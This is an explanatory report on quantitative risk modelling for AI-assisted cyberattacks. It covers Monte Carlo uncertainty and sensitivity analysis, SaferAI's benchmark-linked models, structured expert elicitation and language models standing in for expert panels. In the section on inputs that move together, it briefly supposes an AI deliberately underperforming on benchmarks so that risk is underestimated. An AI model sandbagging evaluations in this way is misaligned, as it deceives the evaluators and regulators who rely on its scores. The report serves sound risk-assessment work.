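2. The ends of a normal distribution's 90% range lie 1.645 standard deviations from the middle. The first two ranges reach a factor of 2 either way, so their standard deviations on the log scale are ln 2 ÷ 1.645 = 0.421. The third reaches a factor of 3, which gives ln 3 ÷ 1.645 = 0.668.
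3. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The total is 0.421² + 0.421² + 0.668², or about 0.80, and its square root is 0.895.
4. The 90% range for the added loss therefore reaches a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.895), or about 4.36, either way. It runs from $2 million ÷ 4.36, about $0.5 million, to $2 million × 4.36, about $8.7 million.

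The whole range is below the $10 million limit, and the chance of exceeding it is about 3.6%. If all three quantities were at the top of their ranges, the added loss would be $24 million, but the chance that all three are that high or higher is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

The average added loss is about $3 million, above the median because a few very bad outcomes raise it. The developer's claim doesn't specify which figure has to stay below $10 million. The median, the average and the top of the 90% range all do, but a regulator who accepts at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit would reject the claim. Developers and regulators should agree on the figure before anyone runs the simulation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to set such limits.

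### Dividing the variance among the inputs

The third step of the calculation also shows where the uncertainty comes from. The loss per successful attack contributes 0.446 of the total variance of 0.801, or about 56%. The number of attacks and the rise in the success rate contribute about 22% each.

These shares can help the developer decide what to investigate. If the economics team established that each success costs exactly $1 million, the 90% range for the added loss would narrow to between $0.75 million and $5.3 million. If the threat intelligence team instead established that there are exactly 100 attacks a year, the range would still be $0.55 million to $7.3 million.

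The shares add up to 100% because the inputs don't interact on the log scale. They do interact when the result is in dollars, where the loss per attack alone accounts for 45.8% of the variance, each of the other two inputs alone accounts for 15.8%, and interactions account for the remaining 22.6%. Analysts call such shares Sobol' indices, and *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes two versions. The main effect is the share an input accounts for alone, and the total index adds every interaction that input takes part in. The total index for the loss per attack is about 65%.

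A large gap between the two figures for an input is a sign that its interactions with other inputs matter, as *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) explains. Analysts of larger models often calculate only these two figures, because the number of possible interactions doubles with every input added.

For a slow model, even these methods may need too many runs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes two options that need fewer. In the Morris method, the analyst changes one input at a time from many starting points, which is enough to screen out inputs that hardly matter. The analyst can also fit a fast approximation, or surrogate, to a limited number of runs and study the surrogate instead.

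### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published one of the first attempts to apply these methods to harm from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general approach, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

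Each model starts from a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Of the 560 possible combinations, the researchers kept nine, favouring attacks that are already common, that the attackers could realistically carry out and that AI was likely to help with. They graded the attackers on a RAND scale, from hobbyists at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5.

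SaferAI then splits the risk in each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The product of these factors is the expected loss per year. The running example combines the first two factors into "attacks per year". SaferAI separates them because AI might bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often.

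The probability of success has further parts, one for each step the attacker must complete. The estimate for each step is conditional on the attacker having completed the one before, so the researchers can multiply the estimates.

The next step is a baseline for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The researchers built it from historical data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, wrote new reasons to support them, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three. They had raised the probability of one step from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. The test is weak because it involved only one reviewer, who had been warned, but he was evidently not approving everything he received.

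To add AI to the models, the researchers linked the factors to two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, they asked what its value would be if a given task were the hardest that the AI could solve. The answers came from nine human experts for one of the models and from a language model simulating five experts for the other eight.

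In the Bayesian network, the factors depend on the benchmark scores, and the expected loss depends on the factors. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's ranges. This keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates together, whereas drawing each factor separately would mix them with other experts' more optimistic estimates.

### What the nine models found

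Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best AI available in late 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The second was a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved a lot since then, so today's models are probably closer to the second level.

| Attacker level | Attack | Expected loss with late-2025 AI, compared with the baseline |
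|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | Higher (the largest increase) |
| 2 | Data theft | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing and selling access to networks | Higher |
| 3 | Denial of service | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Disruption of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Disruption of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
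| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

Expected losses were higher again at the second level. The size of the increase did not clearly depend on the attackers' skill.

The two decreases arose partly because the language model lowered some of its estimates, on the grounds that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which reduces the average even if the best estimate stays the same. In the running example, the average added loss is $3 million only because the ranges are wide. If the teams narrowed them, the average would fall towards $2 million, even if they had learned nothing reassuring about the model.

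The researchers also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. They used Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors by averaging each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could have changed. Because the factors multiply, the shares depend only on the logarithms of their proportional changes. For example, if the number of attackers doubled and the damage per attack quadrupled, the risk would rise eightfold, and the method would attribute a third of that rise to the number of attackers and two thirds to the damage per attack.

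No factor was the main driver in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, partly because the language model predicted that attackers would worry about getting caught and lack the infrastructure for more attempts.

A factor can drive the increase in risk without driving the uncertainty about it, so the researchers measured the uncertainty separately, using Borgonovo's delta. This measures how far the distribution of the total would shift if one factor's value were known. All four factors contributed about equally, so investigating any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty. In the running example, by contrast, the economics team is the obvious place to start investigating.

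The uncertainty also grew with the AI's ability in almost every case. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Inputs that move together

The calculation for the running example treats the three inputs as independent, but all three could be high for the same reason, such as criminals being better organised than the teams believe. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5 on the log scale, the median stays at $2 million, but the 90% range widens to between $0.26 million and $15 million, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises from 3.6% to about 10%. The teams' individual ranges are unchanged, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem.

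SaferAI's method of drawing all of a run's values from one expert accounts for correlation that comes from the expert's general outlook, but not for real-world links between the quantities. For example, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, and that their models leave this out. An analyst could add this link, but someone would have to estimate its strength.

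Murray and colleagues also describe a larger common cause, which is that all nine models assume the benchmark scores are accurate. If testers had failed to bring out an AI's full ability, or the AI had deliberately underperformed, every model would underestimate the risk. They expect that the probability of this would outweigh every other number if they included it. All three arguments in the developer's table shared the same assumption.

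### Precision within a fixed formula

More runs make a simulation's estimate more precise. With 1,000 runs, the estimated 3.6% chance of exceeding the limit has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and with a million runs the standard error is about 0.02 points. But more runs improve only the precision of the arithmetic. They don't test the formula, which is the same in every run, although a result such as 3.62% can give readers the impression that somebody has tested it.

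Sampling does not vary several of the assumptions in SaferAI's models. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so safeguards do not reduce the estimated risk. They also assume that defenders do not improve their defences in response to AI-assisted attacks. Analysts often include a "leak" term in such networks to allow for unmodelled routes to success, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. The first two assumptions raise the estimated risk and the third lowers it, so nobody can tell from the simulation whether the total is too high or too low.

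The output can also measure something other than what a reader wants to know. SaferAI's ranges express uncertainty about the expected (average) loss, not about how bad a single year could get. Murray and colleagues warn that they probably underestimate the total where rare catastrophes account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such catastrophes separately.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study published by the research organisation GovAI, asked survey respondents what would happen if AI that could help build computer worms were widely available. Their median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, and the probability they gave to at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small, and GovAI stresses that the uncertainty is high.

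### Ranges that are guesses

A simulation is only as reliable as its input ranges. Suppose the teams in the running example are overconfident, and their "90%" ranges each have only a 70% chance of containing the true value. If the distributions are otherwise the same, the real 90% range for the added loss is $0.2 million to $21 million, and the chance of exceeding the limit is about 13%.

Better data would help, but little is available. Attackers publish almost nothing about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. SaferAI tested its reviewer on a model with three falsified steps. For each of these steps, the reasons given for the original estimate end with a warning that the source material is weak.

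SaferAI also ran its model of ransomware attacks on small companies with both the human experts' and the language model's estimates, and found that the results depended heavily on who supplied the numbers. The experts' estimates produced a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also produced results so skewed by a few very bad outcomes that the average was higher than three quarters of the simulated values.

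An honest analysis may produce a range of results too wide to be useful, which gives modellers a reason to narrow the input ranges until the output looks acceptable. Ranges chosen this way are worse than guesses. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges, and quote the philosophers of science Funtowicz and Ravetz, who call it pseudo-science when "uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate".

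In the running example, the check should begin with the economics team, whose range accounts for more than half of the variance. Nobody has yet asked the team why it chose $3 million as the upper end of that range. If the upper end were $5 million instead, with the lower end at $0.2 million to match, the top of the 90% range for the added loss would rise from $8.7 million to about $13 million.

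## Asking experts for numbers and reasons

Structured expert judgement is a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates and recording their uncertainty and reasons. It is a way of finding out where numbers such as the economics team's $3 million came from. Nuclear regulators and climate scientists use it when they have too little data to calculate a risk directly.

### A question in four parts

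SaferAI used a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. As Murray and colleagues describe it, experts first study the evidence and answer alone. They then discuss their answers as a group, revise them privately, and leave the analyst to combine the revised estimates. For each quantity, an expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
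2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The fourth question is unusual. Analysts more often fix the confidence in advance and ask for, say, a 90% range, and experts tend to respond with ranges that are too narrow. With IDEA, experts choose a range that seems natural to them and then say how confident they are that it contains the true value.

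Suppose the head of the economics team keeps her best guess of $1 million and her range of $0.33 million to $3 million, but says she is only 75% confident in the range. The analyst can convert this to a 90% range. On a bell curve, a 75% range ends 1.15 standard deviations from the middle and a 90% range ends 1.645 away, which is 1.43 times as far. Her range extends a factor of 3 either side of her best guess, so the 90% range extends a factor of 3^1.43, or about 4.8, from $0.21 million to $4.8 million. The top of the 90% range for the added loss then rises from $8.7 million to about $12.7 million, which is over the developer's limit.

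She also gives her reason, which is that the largest loss in an insurer's records was $3 million. During the discussion, someone from the incident response team points out that this insurer never pays out more than $3 million on a policy. The economics team had mistaken a limit on payouts for a limit on losses, and nobody would have found the mistake by looking at the range.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make the experts question their reasoning, not to produce agreement. If they still disagree afterwards, the analyst averages their estimates and records the disagreement.

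### Delphi, SHELF and Cooke's method

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, the experts never meet. They send in estimates with written reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and they revise until their answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study usually takes three to four months, and the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A study of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and took years.

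Delphi can also handle very large panels. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. A panel of that size can't discuss each member's reasons the way a group of nine can.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts meet with a facilitator. Each expert first writes down their own judgements, then the experts discuss them and settle on a single probability distribution. Since they rarely agree completely, the facilitator asks them what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This forces the group to deal with its differences, but a persuasive member can influence the result too much.

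Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. It does not require them to agree.

| Procedure | How experts exchange views | Where the final estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | Anonymous written summaries | Repeated revision, then an average or median |
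| SHELF | A meeting with a facilitator | A distribution the group agrees on |
| Cooke's method | They need not exchange views | An average weighted by test results |
| IDEA | A discussion between two private estimates | An average, often with equal weights |

### Scoring two economists

Suppose the developer hires two outside economists, A and B, to estimate the loss per attack. It first gives them ten questions whose answers it already knows, such as what percentage of attacked hospitals paid a ransom last year. For each question, each economist gives a median and a 90% range. The median and the two ends of the range divide the possible answers into four parts, and the analyst counts how often the true answer fell in each part.

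| Where the true answer fell | Expected for a perfectly calibrated expert | Economist A | Economist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the range | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the bottom of the range and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the median and the top of the range | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the range | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

The truth fell outside B's ranges six times out of ten, when it should have done so about once. Cooke's method turns these counts into a weight:

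1. Let *s* be the observed share of answers in each part and *p* the expected share. The analyst adds up *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*) over the four parts and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. This gives 1.5 for A and 15.0 for B.
2. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by chance. From a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is 0.68 for A and 0.0018 for B. (With only ten questions, this is a rough approximation.)
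3. The information score rewards narrow ranges. If A's range is typically 20% to 80% and B's is 40% to 60%, their scores are 0.23 and 1.15, measured against a flat distribution from 0% to 100%.
4. The weight is the product of the two scores, 0.155 for A and 0.0021 for B. As shares of the total, A gets about 99% and B about 1%.

B's answers are five times as informative as A's, but B still gets little weight because the answers are so badly calibrated. If A sees a 5% chance that an attack costs more than $5 million and B sees almost none, the combined chance is 2.5% with equal weights and 4.9% with Cooke's weights.

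The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. This is hard to ensure for AI, because there are few recorded cases of the harms developers worry about. An economist who knows how often hospitals paid ransoms last year may know little about what criminals will do with a new model.

Weighting doesn't always change the result much either. Lorenz and Fritz discuss a 2019 study in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the median with Cooke's weights was close to the median with equal weights.

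### Five hacking tasks and two groups of experts

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot study published by SaferAI in March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues examined a single probability, the chance that a criminal group would create working malware for an attack on a large American company. Professional forecasters had earlier put this chance at 25% without a language model. The experts estimated how far it would rise if the group had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty.

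Murray and colleagues chose five tasks from the Cybench benchmark and measured the difficulty of each by how long the fastest human team had needed to solve it. These times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could reliably solve.

Eleven of the twenty people invited accepted, and seven took part to the end. They met online for two hours in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Each task took 15 minutes, half for reading and a first estimate, five minutes for discussion and the rest for a revised estimate. The researchers later removed the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

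The published estimates after discussion were:

| Fastest human time on the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The last row contains only five people's answers, three from Group A and two from Group B, but the gap between the groups is large, and they had different reasons. Group A thought that many criminal groups have weak technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that a benchmark task is a neat, isolated puzzle, whereas a malware project has many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

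This disagreement is about a structural assumption, how skill on the benchmark relates to success in a real attack, so more precise benchmark scores would not settle it. Murray and colleagues suggest studies that directly measure how much a model helps people, which would leave the experts less to infer.

It isn't clear how much the discussions caused the split. Members of Group A gave 35–55% and members of Group B gave 25–30% before they discussed the 42-minute task, but each group had already discussed the easiest task. One member of Group B dropped from 75% to 30% on that easiest task after talking to the others. The discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the member may have given in to the group.

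The experts' questions were as useful as their estimates. They asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Several had made different assumptions about these points when giving their estimates. One also admitted that they might have overrated the hardest task because they were bad at Java, the programming language it used. All of these points could go on the merged list of assumptions.

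The study's overall estimate was 30–35% for the models available at the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve all of Cybench. The first estimate is now out of date. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, so the bottom of the table, where the experts disagreed most, now applies to existing models.

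### Fifty estimates from each expert

For the cyber models published in December 2025, SaferAI needed many more numbers. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached agreed to work on one of the nine models, which describes ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. IDEA requires four numbers for each of these 50 estimates, so each expert had to give 200 numbers in each of two rounds, plus the reasons. Between the rounds, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) led an online discussion.

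The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues caution that this may be partly arithmetic, because a probability can't exceed 100% but a number of attackers has no upper limit.

A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a number that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of ability. A facilitator who sees only the group's average would miss both.

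The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This is a weaker check than Cooke's test questions, because the whole group could be wrong.

The reasons given in the discussion challenge several assumptions that a modeller could easily make without noticing:

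| Quantity | Reason from the discussion | Assumption it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Joining a ransomware gang takes money and contacts; one gang, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin | Lack of technical skill is what keeps people out |
| Attempts per attacker | Attacking more often may be too risky | Attackers make as many attempts as they can |
| Success at running malicious code | AI may help the weaker groups most, but they may attack less often | The average group is behind the average attack |
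| Chance that the victim pays | A model trained to be good at coding may not be good at negotiating | Ability on hacking tasks carries over to persuasion |
| Size of the ransom | Gangs already demand what they think the victim can afford | Better attackers collect more |

The third row would also matter in the running example. If AI doubles the success rate of many small groups that rarely attack, the average success rate per group rises much more than the success rate per attack. The developer's formula multiplies the success rate by the number of attacks, so the rate must be per attack. The incident response team would have to confirm that this was the rate it supplied.

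### Many narrow questions or one broad one

SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks on the human estimates for this one model. At that price, estimates for all nine models would cost about $90,000. A developer could save most of the money by asking the experts for the total loss directly.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These numbers are easy to compare with a limit on risk, but they don't show which steps towards an epidemic the experts thought would become easier.

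Experts told SaferAI that they found narrow questions easier to think about, and a developer can match a narrow question to a particular test or safeguard. But Murray and colleagues point out that a detailed model leaves out some of the ways an attack could succeed, while an expert who estimates the overall chance of success may allow for them without listing them. Experts answering narrow questions may also imagine different methods for different steps, so that the combined estimate describes an attack nobody would carry out.

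Small errors can also compound. If ten factors are each 10% too high, their product is about 2.6 times what it should be (1.1¹⁰). Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but errors from a shared bias do not.

A critic raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of its work. The critic argued that if experts agree on all the narrow questions but not on the total risk, they must disagree about the formula that connects the two. The organiser chose that formula, so the disagreement doesn't appear in the model. The critic thought experts would be more likely to consider effects such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers, or heavy losses making defenders improve, if they were asked for the total.

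SaferAI replied that experts who give different totals may have different scenarios in mind, and that narrow questions can separate this from real disagreement. It cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 which found that splitting a question up gave better results, but acknowledged that they might not apply to its kind of model. It said it would like to ask both broad and narrow questions and use the broad answers to check the detailed model, but had not had the time or money.

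Asking both seems worthwhile, because the broad question adds only one item to a long questionnaire. Suppose the experts in the running example estimate the total added loss at $6 million, three times the formula's $2 million. The facilitator can ask them what accounts for the difference. If they answer that new groups will start attacking, they have found the structural assumption about the number of attacks that the author made when writing the formula. The broad question should come first, before the experts see the formula.

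### Language models in place of the panel

Since experts are slow and expensive, several researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Barrett and colleagues, who calculated how much confidence a safety case about hacking could support, gave a language model 50 short expert profiles, such as one of a macroeconomist. According to Murray and colleagues, the profiles captured different aspects of a task and improved the predictions.

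SaferAI gave its five simulated experts longer profiles, all in cybersecurity. Before relying on them, it tested whether they could recognise harder tasks, whether their risk estimates rose with task difficulty, and whether they reacted sensibly to stronger attackers and defenders. They passed, and they also agreed closely with Group B, the more cautious of the two pilot groups. Most of these tests show that the answers are consistent with one another, which is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it.

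SaferAI then compared the simulated experts with the nine human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies several quantities, these gaps compound. If three estimates are each half as large, the result is an eighth as large.

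Some of the simulated answers were also illogical. According to the instructions, an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones, yet the language model sometimes estimated less risk for the more capable AI. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the results, so SaferAI used only one round.

Lorenz and Fritz ran a more thorough validation, mainly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They first used questions with known answers, hiding one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, showing a panel of five simulated experts the other systems' scores, and asking for the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the two models' panels were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the other systems' average score would have been wrong by 12 to 20 points.

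Most of this success depended on knowing which AI system was being scored. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation with the true scores fell sharply and became negative on two of the benchmarks. The panels evidently knew a lot about how AI systems compare, but this doesn't show that they know how criminals behave, which is the harder part of a risk model.

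The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated SaferAI's two human studies. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. SaferAI's simulated experts had given answers closer to Group B's. A developer could therefore report that its language model agreed with human experts whichever group the model matched.

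Both panels at first gave ransom estimates that were too low for the ransomware model, and their reasons showed why. The question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. The information sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of ability. Two teams in a company could have the same misunderstanding. A cheap simulated panel might be good for finding ambiguous questions before the human experts see them.

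Profiles create less variety than they seem to. Different profiles on the same model gave estimates 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same profile on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the simulated discussion, the gap between profiles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round estimates and by the disagreement between models. Even this may understate the uncertainty, because models from different companies make correlated errors.

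One clear advantage of their method is that a developer can repeat it whenever the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to the ice-sheet study, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening the human panel would have taken months, and its members might have stuck to their old answers.

### Overconfidence, anchoring and one-sided panels

The best evidence on reducing overconfidence comes from other fields. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tried the four-part question on epidemiologists and ecologists. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time, so they were still overconfident, but less so than with the usual three-part question, in which the researcher sets the level of confidence. An analyst who uses IDEA should therefore expect experts' ranges to be somewhat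 too narrow even after conversion.

Cooke's weights also seem to help. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 studies, deriving the weights from some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. The weighted average beat the equal-weighted one in 26 of the 33. However, Cooke was assessing his own method, and suitable test questions were available in all of these studies. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises but weighted their judgments equally.

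Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen earlier. Everyone in the pilot saw the 25% baseline first, then worked through the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task. Presenting the tasks in random order would remove that pressure, although the pilot did not test this.

SaferAI's baseline models carry a similar risk, because experts reviewed finished numbers instead of producing their own. The reviewer who objected to the falsified figure of 85% suggested 60%, still above the original 50%. Anchoring would produce this result, but a single answer can't show that it was the cause. Several experts could build models separately and then compare them, but Murray and colleagues note that this would take more resources. An easier precaution is to hide the existing estimate until the expert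 has written down their own.

No formula can correct for a panel whose members all think alike. On the hardest task in the pilot, a developer that consulted only Group B would have reported 38%, and one that consulted only Group A would have reported about 72%. In either case, the panel's members would have appeared to mostly agree. Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, so organisers often recruit people they already know. One member of the pilot's panel was also an author of the study. In the running example, the developer could ask each expert to name a competent person who disagrees with them, and invite some of those people before collecting the first estimates.

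## What each method reveals and misses

The simulation of the running example estimated the added loss at between $0.5 million and $8.7 million a year, with a 3.6% chance of exceeding the developer's $10 million limit. The number of attacks varied from run to run, but each run assumed the same number with the model as without it. An analyst on the threat intelligence team objects because she thinks the model will make attacks cheaper and therefore more frequent, and that there could be 300 a year.

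### A loss outside the simulated range

Her figure changes the calculation as follows:

1. Without the model, 100 attacks at a 10% success rate and $1 million each cost the victims $10 million.
2. With the model, 300 attacks at a 12% success rate lead to 36 successes, which cost $36 million.
3. The added loss is $36 million − $10 million = $26 million.

This is three times the top of the simulated range and well above the limit. Most of it comes from the extra attacks. If the number of attacks tripled and the success rate stayed at 10%, the added loss would still be $20 million.

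A wider range for the number of attacks would not have revealed the problem, because the original formula assumes that all the attacks would have happened anyway. For 300 attacks, it gives 300 × 0.02 × $1 million = $6 million. The sensitivity analysis didn't reveal the problem either, and instead directed attention to the economics team, whose estimate of the loss per attack accounted for 56% of the variance.

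The parametric model works well once somebody has named the assumption. The safety case then includes a growth factor, *g*, for the number of attacks after release. With the other quantities at their best estimates, the added loss in millions of dollars is 100 × (0.12*g* − 0.10), or 12*g* − 10, which reaches the limit when *g* is about 1.67. The analyst therefore doesn't have to be right about 300 attacks, since about 167 would break the claim.

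She may well be wrong about 300. Experts in SaferAI's ransomware study pointed out that joining a gang takes money and contacts, which a better model does not supply. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that the number of attacks stays the same, 30% that it doubles and 20% that it triples. A new simulation, with the other ranges unchanged, gives these results:

| Attacks with the model | Her probability | Added loss at the best estimates | Chance of exceeding $10 million |
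|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 50% | $2 million | 3.6% |
| Twice as many | 30% | $14 million | 67% |
| Three times as many | 20% | $26 million | 89% |

Weighted by the analyst's probabilities, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 40%. On the log scale, growth in attacks now accounts for about 64% of the variance, while the share from loss per attack falls to about 22%. The developer should therefore investigate growth first. Calculating these shares required both the simulation and the analyst's probabilities.

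### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The example is invented, so it can't show how often a real result depends on such a choice. One way to find out is to give several teams the same problem. Between 1998 and 2001, a European project called ASSURANCE had seven teams analyse the risks of one ammonia storage plant. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The teams came from companies, research institutes, a university and a British regulator. They all had the same documents, one visit to the site and the chance to question the staff.

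Six of the teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. Their estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For a break in one 10-inch pipe, the highest was 20,000 times the lowest. The teams had assumed pipe lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and usage from 20 hours a year to continuous. Elsewhere, some teams had taken different numbers from the same source of failure data.

The coordinators then set common values for the lengths of the pipes, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows how many times larger the highest estimate was than the lowest, for six of the accidents:

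| Accident | First estimates | With common values |
|---|---|---|
| Break in the 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Major leak from the 8-inch feeding pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues say the remaining differences were mostly one to two orders of magnitude. But in their figures, the estimates for four of the 11 accidents still differed by more than a factor of 100. For the truck's tank, the gap grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

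The disagreement about the truck unloading arm came mainly from one team, which divided the accident into four causes, such as the truck moving unintentionally. It found published failure rates for only one of the four. Its guesses about the other three dominated the result, which was 350 times the next highest estimate. The project treated this as an outlier, but the team may have been right to include causes the others left out. The exercise compared the teams only with each other, so it can't show whose estimate was best.

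The teams also disagreed about how far the ammonia would spread. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean the whole tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed a hole in the roof. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, a planner would have drawn a danger zone of 570 metres using one team's results and 3,800 metres using another's, which covers 44 times the area.

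The share of the spread that came from the analysts' choices varied greatly. Their choices caused nearly all of it for the 10-inch pipe, where using common values reduced the spread from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6. For the truck unloading arm, common values hardly helped, although much of the remaining spread came from one team's choice of causes. Lauridsen and colleagues call scenario definitions and input assumptions "probably the most important source" of uncertainty. They thought the physics was mostly well understood. When the teams calculated the flow from a broken pipe next to a tank, they all used the same standard equation and got similar answers. AI evaluators have no standard equation for converting a test score into a number of attacks, so they have even more choices to make.

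### Judgement without a calculation

The seventh team in the ASSURANCE project counted how many independent failures would have to coincide for each accident to happen, instead of estimating frequencies, and treated accidents that needed more failures as less likely. This method ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, whereas the other six teams all ranked it among the least likely. It also ranked the failure of the ship unloading arm among the least likely, although four of the other six teams had initially estimated it to be the most likely of all.

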